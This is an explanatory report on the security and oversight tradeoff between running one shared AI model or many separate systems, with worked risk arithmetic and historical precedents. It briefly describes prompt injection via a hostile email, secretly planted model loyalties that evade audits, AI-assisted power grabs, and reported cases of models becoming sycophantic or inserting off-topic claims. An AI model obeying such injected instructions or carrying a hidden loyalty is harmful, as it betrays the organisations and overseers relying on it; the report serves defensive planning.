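# One shared AI model or many separate systems: the security and oversight tradeoff

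## One AI system or many: what is being chosen

An organisation that adopts AI has to decide how many separate systems to run. It can use one model from one supplier, with one set of supporting software, for nearly all its work. Or it can let each department choose its own model and tools, and approve each choice separately. The decision affects security because a fault or an attack in a shared system can reach every task that depends on it. It also affects oversight because people have to test, approve and monitor every system the organisation adds.

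The models in question are foundation models, large AI models that learn from broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Before them, a bank would typically have trained one model to spot fraud and another to sort its post. Now a single model can do both jobs under different instructions. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when decision-makers share models and data, points out that developers recover the enormous cost of training only by reusing the model many times, so some sharing comes with the technology. Bommasani and colleagues already worried that a flaw in the common model might cause the same failures in every model adapted from it, unless the adaptation removes the flaw.

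The stack is the model together with everything it runs on and through, including the cloud, gateway, tools, permissions, logs and monitoring. In a monoculture, most uses depend on the same model or stack. In a fragmented stack, different uses run on systems that are chosen and approved separately.

The example from here on is an imaginary insurer with twelve AI workflows in four departments. Customer service uses AI to answer emails, summarise phone calls and translate letters. The claims department uses it to read claim forms, estimate repair costs and flag suspected fraud. The software team uses it to write code, review code and look for security holes. The finance and legal office uses it to draft contracts, search company records and prepare the monthly accounts.

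### The layers of a stack

Many of these workflows would run on agents, meaning AI models that plan their own steps and use other software to carry them out. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides an agent into four components in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). The model supplies the reasoning. The harness holds the model's instructions and guardrails, such as a rule that a person must confirm any payment above a certain sum. The tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a claims database, and the environment is where the agent runs and what it can reach from there. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes countries, gives a slightly different list that adds memory, external data sources and planning workflows.

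A few more layers matter for an organisation than for a single agent. The table lists them and shows the consequence of sharing each one across all twelve of the insurer's workflows.

| Layer | What it does | If all twelve workflows share it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets requests and decides what to do next | One blind spot, or one input that defeats its safeguards, works everywhere |
| Harness | Gives the model its instructions and limits | One badly written rule applies to every task |
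| Tools and data | Let the model read records and act on them | One poisoned document can mislead every workflow that reads it |
| Permissions | Decide which accounts and files each agent may touch | One stolen credential opens everything |
| Gateway | Passes requests to one or more models and applies common rules to them | One outage stops all twelve, and one break-in exposes all their traffic |
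| Cloud | Supplies the computers | One outage stops all twelve |
| Logs and monitoring | Record what the systems did and raise alarms | One gap hides misbehaviour anywhere |

Different companies often supply the items in different rows. The shared responsibility framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) treats agentic platform and framework providers, application developers and data providers as separate parties. An organisation can therefore share the items in some rows and separate those in others, so "one or many" is a question for each row.

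Suppose the claims department and the software team both use the same Claude model, but through different clouds and with different permissions. A weakness in the model then threatens both, while a stolen password threatens only one. Now suppose they use models from different developers but send every request through one gateway. A quirk of one model then affects only one department, but a break-in at the gateway affects both. Someone who counted only models would call the second arrangement diverse and overlook the separate access in the first.

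Many attacks also remain possible after the model is changed. Anthropic points out that good training doesn't fully protect a model if its harness is badly set up, its tools allow too much or attackers can reach its environment. The standard example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads while working. An email to the insurer might tell the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. Whether the agent obeys depends partly on the model, but it can forward the messages only if its tools and permissions allow it, and these can be identical under four different models.

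Variety in one row also tends to produce concentration in another. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on usage records from companies that buy Datadog's monitoring software, says that spreading calls across many model providers makes it hard to enforce safety and compliance standards consistently, or to switch smoothly when a provider slows down. Datadog's remedy is a gateway, a single piece of software through which all the calls pass. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, the head of AI at Sri Lanka Telecom says his company built one for much the same reason, after constant changes by its suppliers kept forcing it to rework its software. A company that adds models to depend less on any one of them may therefore end up depending on its gateway.

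Not every row shows concentration. Plumb (2026), in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending*, reports that the median enterprise runs three orchestration platforms at once. These products coordinate agents and the steps of their work. An enterprise with three of them has a fragmented stack even if all three use the same model.

### Three uses for a second model

When a company announces that it uses several models, it may be describing any of three arrangements, and they protect against different things.

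The most common arrangement is plain fragmentation. The insurer runs claims on one developer's model and software work on another's because each department liked the one it tried. If the claims model fails, claims processing stops, and the other model can't take over because nobody has connected it to the claims database or tested it on claim forms. The insurer does gain containment, since the failure in claims does not spread to software work.

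Redundancy means having a second system that is tested and ready to do the same job as the first. It keeps work going when a supplier has an outage or withdraws a model. Keeping the second system ready takes the most work, and recent evidence suggests that few organisations have done it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the technology news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of all respondents, 47% said their company had replaced the model inside a working AI system in the previous twelve months while leaving the surrounding application in place. Among those, 70% said the swap had taken a few weeks or more of engineering beyond the change of model, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% described it as almost no effort. For 45%, the new model did worse and the company either reworked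 the application or went back to the old model.

Switching models can take weeks because engineers fit prompts, tools and tests to the model they started with. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that a new model may act differently inside software built for the old one. Further training on a company's own examples makes a model harder to replace, because that training does not carry over to the new one. PayPal cut back on such training partly for this reason. A gateway lets engineers change the model with one line of code, but they still have to check that the application works afterwards. These swaps were presumably mostly planned, and a company that lost its model overnight would have to do the same weeks of work while its service was down.

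Redundancy also does not help with a failure that nobody has noticed. If an attacker has quietly steered the claims model into approving certain false invoices, the insurer has no reason to switch to its spare. To catch the problem, it needs an independent check, which is a review of the model's work by another system that does not share its faults. A second model might read each payment decision before the money is sent and hold back those that look wrong. The value of this check depends almost entirely on whether the two models share faults. Researchers have measured how often different models make the same mistakes, and this report gives their results later. An independent check would not keep the claims department running if the first model went down, because there would be no decisions to review.

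The same two models could serve in all of these arrangements, so the number of models is a poor guide to protection. Sometimes a second model even adds risk. In an example from Marshall, Adobe's marketing agent has a cheaper model pick out the relevant background material before a larger model answers the request. This is a sensible way to save money, but the task now needs both models to work. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one would fail is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, nearly twice the risk of using one.

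### Twelve workflows and a 5% risk

To see how much protection fragmentation gives, suppose that each AI system the insurer runs has a 5% chance each year of a serious compromise, and that a compromise takes down every workflow on that system. The 5% is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has a reliable figure for the real chance.

With one system, there is a 5% chance each year that all twelve workflows fail together and a 95% chance that none fail. The expected loss is 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 workflows a year.

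Now the insurer gives each department its own system, so four systems carry three workflows each. Suppose for now that they fail independently. The chance that all four go the year without a compromise is 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. The chance of at least one compromise is 18.5%, nearly four times the 5% for a single shared system. The chance of losing all twelve workflows is 0.05⁴, or 0.000625%, which is one year in 160,000. The expected loss is 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.6 workflows, the same as before.

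So splitting the work has not changed the average, but the insurer now faces more frequent, minor problems instead of a rare disaster.

Independence is a generous assumption, though. All four systems might run in the same cloud, or the models might have learned from much the same text, or a single attack might work on all of them. Any of these could be a common cause, a single fault or event that makes several systems fail at once. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance of an event that takes down all four, and keep each system's total risk at 5% so that the comparison stays fair. Each system's separate risk *q*, in years when the common event does not happen, then has to satisfy

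0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.05,

which gives *q* of about 3.06%. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.98 × (1 − *q*)⁴, or about 13.5%. The chance of total loss is 0.02 + 0.98*q*⁴. The second term is less than one in a million, so total loss has a probability of about 2.0%, practically all of it from the common cause.

| Workflows lost in a year | One system | Four independent systems | Four systems, 2% common cause |
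|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 81.5% | 86.5% |
| Three | 0 | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Six | 0 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Nine | 0 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| All twelve | 5% | 0.000625% | 2.0% |
| Expected number lost | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A 2% chance of failure from a common cause, within each system's total risk of 5%, makes total loss 3,200 times more likely than it would be if the systems failed independently. The insurer still benefits from having four systems, since it expects total loss one year in fifty instead of one in twenty with a single system, but the benefit is much smaller than it would be under independence.

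Adding more systems will not recover the difference. If the insurer gave each of its twelve workflows its own system, with the same 2% common cause, the chance of at least one compromise would rise to about 32%. The chance of losing everything would stay at 2.0%, because it cannot fall below the probability of the common cause. If the whole 5% came from common causes, four systems would fail exactly as one system does, and the insurer would gain no security from paying for four sets of contracts and approvals.

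A common cause of failure also limits how much redundancy can reduce risk. Suppose the claims department has a tested spare, and "compromise" now means an outage that everyone can see. If each system has a 5% chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.05², or 0.25%. With the 2% common cause, that chance rises to about 2.1%. The spare still cuts the risk by more than half, but a second spare would not reduce most of the remaining risk.

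Since the expected loss is the same in every column, the choice depends on how the harm grows with the number of workflows lost. If losing twelve is exactly twelve times as bad as losing one, the insurer has no reason, on these numbers, to prefer any arrangement, but the harm usually won't be proportional. Losing all twelve at once may be far more than twelve times as bad, because no department can take over another's work and the company may have to stop trading. On the other hand, each compromise requires its own investigation, letters to customers and perhaps a report to the regulator, however small the system.

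Suppose any year with a compromise costs a fixed amount *F*, and losing all twelve workflows costs an additional *K*. Going from one system to four, with the 2% common cause, raises the yearly chance of paying *F* from 5% to 13.5% and lowers the chance of paying *K* from 5% to 2%. The change is worth making if 0.03*K* exceeds 0.085*F*, which means *K* must be more than about 2.8 times *F*. Under full independence the threshold is nearly the same, about 2.7, but the saving is larger when *K* is above it. An insurer that would go out of business if all its AI stopped should split its workflows across several systems, but one that could work on paper for a week and dreads each separate data breach probably should not.

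This comparison favors separate systems by making two assumptions. The first is that a compromise stays inside the system where it starts. Real workflows pass material to each other, and a corrupted estimate from claims may end up in the monthly accounts. The second is that each system's risk stays at 5% however many there are. If the same reviewers have to divide their hours among four systems instead of one, they may examine each less well. If the risk per system rose from 5% to 7%, the expected loss would rise from 0.6 workflows to 0.84, and the insurer would have a smaller chance of disaster but a higher average loss. The comparison may also understate the risk to a single system, because one that carries all twelve workflows is a more valuable target and may attract more capable attackers than any of the four smaller ones would.

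### How many model families organisations use in 2026

Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report that 81% of the enterprises they surveyed had at least three model families "in testing or production". Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. A model family is the models from one developer that share a base model, training data or methods. The figure comes from *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of 100 senior executives at companies among the world's 2,000 largest. The most widely circulated version of the figure leaves out the phrase "in testing or production", which would cover a company with one model in daily use and two in a pilot project. Wang and colleagues disclose that the respondents were not a random sample and may over-represent companies that are ahead in AI, and that a16z has invested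 in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

Some reports of this number are wrong or incomplete. Cripps, in *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot*, wrote that the share was "up from 13% last year", but it had risen by 13 percentage points. A chart caption in Messer (2026), *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, describes enterprises as "running" three or more families and doesn't mention testing. A different 81% figure, also in circulation, comes from a poll of 600 chief information officers for the software company Dataiku and is the share who expected to rely on two or more providers in 2026.

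Records of actual use are better evidence than what executives say in surveys, but they don't show exactly how many separate model families an organisation uses. Datadog found that more than 70% of the organisations in its data use three or more models. It counted models rather than families, so a company with two generations of GPT and one Claude model counts as using three. Old models also stay in use. GPT-4o was still the most common model in Datadog's records for March 2026, long after OpenAI had released successors. Okta, whose software handles employees' sign-ins, found that in June 2026 a majority of the more than 20,000 organisations it examined used AI products from more than one company. That figure leaves out models reached through gateways and clouds, which would raise it. It also counts Microsoft and OpenAI as two vendors, although Microsoft built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's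 models, so it overstates the variety.

Using more than one AI provider is less common among smaller companies. Ramp, which handles payments for American businesses, reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of the businesses in its data were paying both OpenAI and Anthropic in January 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner*, published in May 2026, reported that 52% of the businesses that used either company used both. Combined with Ramp's adoption rates for April, this implies that about 23% of all the businesses in its data used both.

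Most large organisations, then, probably now use models from at least two developers somewhere in their work. The largest may use three or more model families, though the evidence for this is thin. These figures don't show how organisations divide work among the models, and spending across the market is far from even. According to *2026* (2026), an annual report on enterprise AI by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, 55% of what enterprises spent on direct access to models went to Anthropic, 31% to OpenAI and 9% to Google. Wang and colleagues, whose firm backs OpenAI, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% in January, when Menlo's previous yearly figure for it was 27%. The two firms measured different things in different samples, so the exact shares are not very reliable, but both found that one supplier received more than half the spending.

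The figures also don't distinguish fragmentation from redundancy or checking, though the reasons companies give are a clue. The 2025 edition of a16z's survey found that enterprises bought from several vendors mainly because different models suited different uses, and less to avoid dependence on one vendor. Plumb describes the use of several orchestration platforms as a deliberate response to distrust of any single vendor. By contrast, when the IBM Institute for Business Value surveyed 1,000 executives, 28% had at least four AI vendors, but organisational fragmentation ranked first among the causes of this variety and the deliberate use of several vendors to reduce risk ranked last. IBM sells software for coordinating such arrangements, so it has an interest in finding them disorderly. Still, its result fits with Marshall's evidence on how long a swap takes, and the survey also found that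 71% of executives would have difficulty switching their main AI vendor or model today. Only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of which vendors, models and infrastructure they depend on, and the rest would struggle to estimate their common-cause risk even roughly.

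## The case for using several different models

Security specialists made the case for variety about two decades before organisations began buying foundation models. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had become a danger to national infrastructure. By one count they cite, Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so a single flaw could expose most of the country's personal computers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had long warned about Microsoft's monopoly, published the report and said its seven authors had reached their conclusions independently.

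### The 2003 argument against Windows

Identical machines have identical flaws. An attacker who finds a hole in one copy of Windows can use it against other copies with little guesswork, which is how worms such as Slammer spread so fast. Geer and colleagues point out that spare machines protect against random faults but not against this kind of attack, because a second Windows server has the same hole as the first, and an attack that can reach both will compromise both. They wanted organisations to use more than one kind of computer and more than one brand of operating system instead.

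Attackers also have a reason to concentrate on whatever most people use. An attack takes about as much work to develop whether it works on 3% or 94% of the world's computers, and the attacker gains more from the larger share. In *Monoculture* (2003), by Geer and Aucsmith, Geer wrote that Windows, which ran on nearly all desktops, attracted nearly all the attacks. Aucsmith replied that diversity has a cost.

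Dependence then tends to deepen. Microsoft tied its applications to its operating system through undocumented interfaces, and people who had to exchange Office files with others could not easily switch. Geer and colleagues also blamed this tight integration for making Windows hard to secure. They estimated that Windows had four to six times as much code as its competitors and, using the rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of code volume, inferred that it had 15 to 35 times as many flaws. That criticism is specific to Windows, though, and would apply equally if it had a tenth of the market.

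"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" mainly proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or in government. It also recommended that Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on rival systems such as Linux, so that customers could switch. It saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies.

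The claim that the 50% cap would eliminate the monoculture risk seems too strong, since an attack on one of two equally common systems could still stop half an industry. The cap also applies to whole industries and governments, so an industry could meet it even if every company in it relied on a single model. If ten insurers of equal size each used a different model for everything, no model would have more than a 10% share, yet each insurer could still lose all its AI at once.

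One insurer also cannot do much about attackers' incentives, which depend on how many customers a model has worldwide. An insurer that divides its work among the three most popular models is using the three most attractive targets. Shared flaws and lock-in are the parts of the 2003 argument that apply directly to a single organisation.

### How a better algorithm can make everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared system can do harm even when nobody attacks it and nothing breaks. In the paper's model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or with a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms go in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, so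 the second firm hires the next person on the list.

In an example with invented numbers, firms choose among three candidates, one excellent and two equally ordinary, and all that matters is hiring the excellent one. Using its own judgement, each firm ranks her first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%, so it is more accurate.

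If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her unless the algorithm ranks her last, so her chance of being hired is 80%. If both use their own judgement, the firm that chooses first hires her 50% of the time. Otherwise it hires one of the ordinary candidates, and the second firm chooses between her and the remaining one. The second firm then hires her if it ranked her first (50%), or if it ranked her second and its first choice has already been hired (half of 30%), so the chance that it hires her is 65%. Her overall chance of being hired is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 82.5%.

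| | Firm 1 hires her | Firm 2 hires her | Either firm hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Only firm 1 uses it | 47.5% | 38% | 85.5% |
| Neither uses it | 41.25% | 41.25% | 82.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. It gets 47.5% instead of 41.25% if the rival relies on its own judgement, and 40% instead of 38% if the rival also uses the algorithm. So both firms adopt it and end up worse off than if it had never existed.

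Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. Second, the firm that hires later does better on average when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the firms' own judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that both will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

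The losses calculated for particular cases are small. In one case with three candidates, sharing the algorithm reduced the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms, it lowered each firm's result from about 0.552 to 0.551. In other constructed cases, the shared algorithm produces a negative total even though a positive one is achievable. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

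A good enough algorithm also removes the problem. If the algorithm in the example ranked the excellent candidate first 70% of the time and second 20% of the time, two firms sharing it would hire her 90% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and found no grave risk to overall welfare in it, but left open whether other models of monoculture carry such a risk.

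The result does not carry over directly to one organisation choosing its own systems. Each firm adopts the algorithm because it ignores the harm to its rival, whereas an insurer bears all the effects of its choice and can pick the arrangement with the best overall result. The loss also arises because both firms choose candidates from the same pool. The insurer's claims and software departments do not compete for the same candidates, so this loss cannot occur between them.

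A narrower lesson does carry over, which is that choosing from two independent rankings can work better than choosing from one. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a hiring committee with two posts to fill. It can take the top two names from one ranking, or it can hire the first, then meet again the next day and form a fresh ranking for the second post. If the committee's judgement is like that of the firms in the example, meeting again raises its chance of hiring the excellent candidate from 80% to 82.5%. The insurer faces a similar choice when it picks a hundred claims out of ten thousand to investigate for fraud. Letting one model choose fifty and a second model choose the rest may catch fraud that the first would have missed, provided the second is about as accurate and judges independently.

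### When every department uses the same AI model

In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) extends the older argument to public agencies that rely on a few AI developers. Two incidents from 2025 illustrate the risk. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was too agreeable, a fault it had not specifically tested for. The company traced the problem to changes in its training signals, including a new use of users' up and down votes. xAI's model, Grok, repeatedly inserted comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. If all four of the insurer's departments had relied on that version of GPT-4o, its fraud reviewers and code reviewers might have become too agreeable on the same day. A department using another developer's model would not have received that update.

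But prue also argues that the leading models have similar architectures, training data and tuning methods, and so may share blind spots. The essay ends with an imagined crisis in which several governments' models all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war. If models fail like that, buying from three developers gives little protection. Perhaps for this reason, as well as using several developers, prue recommends smaller models built for single tasks, chips from makers other than Nvidia and stricter diversity requirements for the most critical uses.

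An organisation that uses AI to check AI also has reason to use different models, because agreement between copies of one model is weak confirmation. Suppose the insurer's claims model passes 10% of false invoices. A second reviewer that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently would pass 10% of those, so 1% of false invoices would get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy with the same instructions, and the mistakes come from a blind spot, all 10% get through. Running a copy again can correct random slips, since a model's answers vary from run to run, but it can't correct an error built into every copy. A different model of equal skill would probably let through between 1% and 10%, and the insurer would have to test the two models together to find the actual figure.

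### A loyalty planted by the supplier

Someone might also plant a fault on purpose. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues considered how a small group might use AI to seize power. One way is to give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to work normally but covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation. They recommend that governments use several suppliers. If a government ran every ministry on one model, whoever had planted a loyalty in it could influence all of them. With four suppliers, the plotter would have to corrupt all four companies or leave much of the government beyond their influence.

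In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted secret loyalties in small open models and found that black-box audits mostly missed them, although screening the training data caught poisoned examples. Customers rarely see a supplier's training data, so they usually can't do that screening, and buying from several suppliers is one of the few precautions left to them.

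However, using several suppliers would not reveal a hidden loyalty, and it gives a plotter more companies to target. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the plotter needs. A coup requires many systems to obey at once, so dividing them among suppliers makes it harder. Stealing the insurer's customer records requires only one system with access to them, and if four suppliers' models all have that access, the thief has four chances instead of one. The protection would also weaken if a loyalty could pass between models, because a developer that trains its model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation, might copy the loyalty by accident.

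### Second sources and the ability to leave

A buyer with an alternative model can refuse a price rise or unwelcome new terms. It can also keep working if it loses access to one model, as happened when access to Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026.

As a precedent, prue cites an American rule for military chips. According to the essay, from the 1960s to the 1980s the Department of Defense required that at least two separate plants be able to make each critical component. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, confirms that the military had a rule of this kind. A supplier, he writes, had to develop a "second source", a domestic producer that could make an electronically and functionally identical product. The rule was meant to protect military systems from production problems and from suppliers leaving the market.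 To comply, firms exchanged designs and enough knowledge of their processes to make the two products match.

The rule therefore provided redundancy, but any flaw in the chip's design would be in both companies' chips. Geer and colleagues thought spare machines useless in that situation. The closest equivalent in AI would be a single model that two companies can each run, such as one whose developer has published its weights. The rule is a precedent for having a second supplier, but only a weak one for having a second kind of model. Mowery does credit the rule, along with other policies, with increasing the number of technical approaches the industry explored, by spreading knowledge and helping new firms enter.

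American agencies may still pay to keep a second source. FAR's *6.202 Establishing or maintaining alternative sources* (2026), part of the federal purchasing rules, lets an agency exclude a particular supplier from a contract to establish or maintain an alternative, for example to ensure continuous supply. The agency's head or a designee must sign a written justification, and no agency is required to exclude a supplier.

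The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests how useful an alternative supplier is in practice. The department had engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI by July 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). In February 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September, more than six months later, that the department had nearly finished the move.

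Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, though the reports of difficulty they link to date from March. They also say the Pentagon won the immediate fight, because it reached deals with other firms that appear to give it more control. Having alternatives improved the Pentagon's bargaining position immediately but did not let it switch quickly.

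### Which premises need evidence

Parts of the case follow from logic alone. Exact copies of a model share its flaws, agreement between copies cannot rule out an error they share, and a buyer with no alternative must accept its supplier's terms or stop work. Relying on one model therefore carries some risks. The claim that several models would carry less risk also depends on assumptions about actual models and organisations, any of which could be false.

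| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Different developers' models have different blind spots | The models often give the same wrong answers |
| An attack on one model fails on the others | Attacks transfer, or work through tools that the models share |
| A different model is a better reviewer than a copy | The different model is less capable and misses more overall |
| A second supplier can take over | The application needs weeks of rework first |
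| Each of several systems is as safe as a single one would be | Reviewers have less time for each system |

An insurer that only wants to keep working through an outage needs a second supplier that can take over, but it can do without most of these. If the insurer is worried about a hidden flaw or a planted loyalty, it needs evidence that its models fail in different ways.

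## The case for one shared system

Geer's critics mostly accepted that identical machines share flaws, but they doubted that adding different machines makes an organisation safer. Somebody has to configure, patch and monitor each extra system, and each one gives attackers another target.

Dave Aucsmith's reply, which appeared beside Geer's article in *Monoculture*, was mainly about money. He wrote that enterprises standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that those savings should be weighed alongside security. A company with two kinds of computer also has to develop its custom applications for both, which costs more and adds complexity. Geer had argued from biology that variety protects a population. Aucsmith answered that living things vary in their defences but share much of their basic chemistry, because it evolved as the most efficient way to do its job. He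 added that airlines don't buy as many types of aircraft as possible just to prevent one design defect from grounding the whole fleet.

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, used Southwest Airlines as an example in a 2004 debate with Geer. Southwest flew only Boeing 737s, so any of its pilots or mechanics could work on any of its planes. According to Information Security News, Charney admitted that an official order grounding the 737 would ground the whole airline, but said Southwest accepted that risk for the savings.

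None of this contradicts Geer's claim about security, and Geer agreed that variety is expensive. In his debate speech, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (Geer, 2004), he described monoculture as a bet against undisclosed and therefore unpatched flaws. If sharing a system only saved money, the insurer would be accepting more risk to cut costs. The case for sharing is much stronger if one system can also be safer than several.

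### One configuration that experts look after

The US Air Force faced this question in 2007, when it planned to run nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University held a workshop of outside experts for its chief information officer. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), advised the Air Force to go ahead. The report sorted attacks by the weakness they exploit, because uniformity makes some attacks harder and others more damaging. The last column of the table adds an equivalent for the insurer.

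| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of using one system | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a system | Experts can set it up carefully once | An agent has access to files it doesn't need |
| Technology | Errors in the software itself | One attack works everywhere | One input defeats the model's safeguards in every department |
| Trust | Misplaced trust between machines or programs | The attacker has fewer different ways in | The accounts agent accepts a corrupted estimate from claims |

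The advice rested on the belief that configuration mistakes were the largest source of weakness. Experts can study and lock down one standard set-up, whereas in a varied network somebody will almost certainly have set up at least one machine badly. But Schneider's report acknowledges that the participants had no data on how common configuration attacks were.

The report also predicted that attackers would respond by looking for flaws in the software, where a monoculture is most exposed. To counter this, it recommended artificial diversity, which means making random changes to each copy of a program that don't affect what it does. Windows Vista already placed parts of the operating system at random addresses in memory, so an attack that relied on a fixed address would probably cause a crash instead of a break-in. This defense works only some of the time, and a crash still causes an outage.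 A year later, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) called a monoculture with automated diversity "a very sensible defense".

Only part of that defence carries over easily to AI. The insurer controls its agents' permissions, tools and instructions, and one expert team could set these up well for all twelve workflows. But the insurer can't randomise the inside of a model it rents. Giving each department different instructions may stop some attacks, but every department still depends on the same model.

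Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report against Windows, later became more sceptical of its argument. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he wrote that the argument understates the cost of variety. Running half a company on Windows and half on Linux would take more expertise, though not twice as much, and he thought one system locked down by experts was far more secure than two run by less expert staff. He added that copies of the same system differ in practice. The Storm worm reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, partly because their owners had different firewalls, antivirus software and settings. He also thought two systems were little better than one, because resilience takes many more, just as South American potatoes owe theirs to hundreds of varieties.

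The point about cost is the most persuasive of these. Geer had already answered the point about differing copies in 2004, when he said that machines can form a monoculture without being identical if enough of them share a vulnerability. The claim that two systems are little better than one seems wrong for an organisation that mainly needs some of its work to survive. If the insurer divided its workflows between two systems that failed independently, each with a 5% yearly risk, its yearly chance of losing all of them would fall from 5% to 0.25%. Schneier still called monoculture dangerous and diversity important, but he thought protecting the existing systems was more important.

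A shared system also lets one team fix a flaw everywhere at once, and people who watch the same system every day learn to recognise when it is behaving oddly. But a bad fix can spread just as quickly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted more than 8.5 million Windows computers. Raghavan and Schneier (2024) argued in *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* that releasing it to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone would have prevented a major failure. The insurer could try each model update on one workflow first, but a weakness attackers were already using would then stay open longer in the other eleven workflows.

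### What breach records show about complexity

*Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security* (Schneier and Vance, 2025) restates Schneier's principle that complex systems are both easier to attack and harder to secure. A study of 445 American hospital groups between 2009 and 2017, by Hüseyin Tanriverdi and two co-authors, gives this principle some support. The groups with the greatest variety of referrals between hospitals were 29% more likely than average to suffer a breach, according to Texas McCombs' *‘Good Complexity’ Can Make Hospital Networks More Cybersecure*. The study also found that a shared platform for managing data could reduce breaches by up to 47% in the most complicated groups. That platform gave varied systems common rules without replacing them, so the result favours sharing one layer more than sharing everything.

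Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, studied 504 American universities over four years and similarly found fewer breaches where a central office made the IT decisions. The benefit was larger at universities with more varied systems. An organisation that runs several systems can therefore still benefit from central control, and may need it more than one that runs a single system.

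The evidence on variety is mixed. *When complexity Becomes Exposure* (Zarfsazi and Parekh, 2026) used company data from 2020 to 2022 and found more breaches at firms with more complex software but fewer at firms with more varied hardware. The link between complex software and breaches was also stronger at firms with more varied hardware, so variety may help least where the software is already hard to manage. All three studies found correlations, and none compared companies using one AI model with companies using several.

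### When an attacker needs only one way in

Machines inside an organisation's network usually trust each other more than they trust outsiders, so an attacker who takes over one can use it to reach the rest. Schneider's report warns that variety among the machines helps such an attacker. Different machines have different flaws, and any one of those flaws may be enough to let the attacker in.

With four independent systems, each with a 5% yearly chance of compromise, the insurer has an 18.5% yearly chance of at least one compromise. If an attacker who controlled one system could always take over the rest, the insurer would have an 18.5% chance of losing all twelve workflows, compared with 5% for a single system. Four systems carry a higher risk of total loss than one if the attacker reaches all the others in more than about 27% of the years with a compromise (0.05 ÷ 0.185).

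Combining several models in one agent can create the same problem. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) examines agent software that uses the output of several models. It concludes that if the software carries out an unsafe action whenever any model proposes it, the most vulnerable model determines how exposed the whole system is. The system can be even more exposed than that model. If each of three models obeys 20% of hidden malicious instructions, and their mistakes are independent, at least one model would obey 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the instructions. Independent mistakes therefore make this arrangement more dangerous, even though they make a second model more useful as a reviewer.

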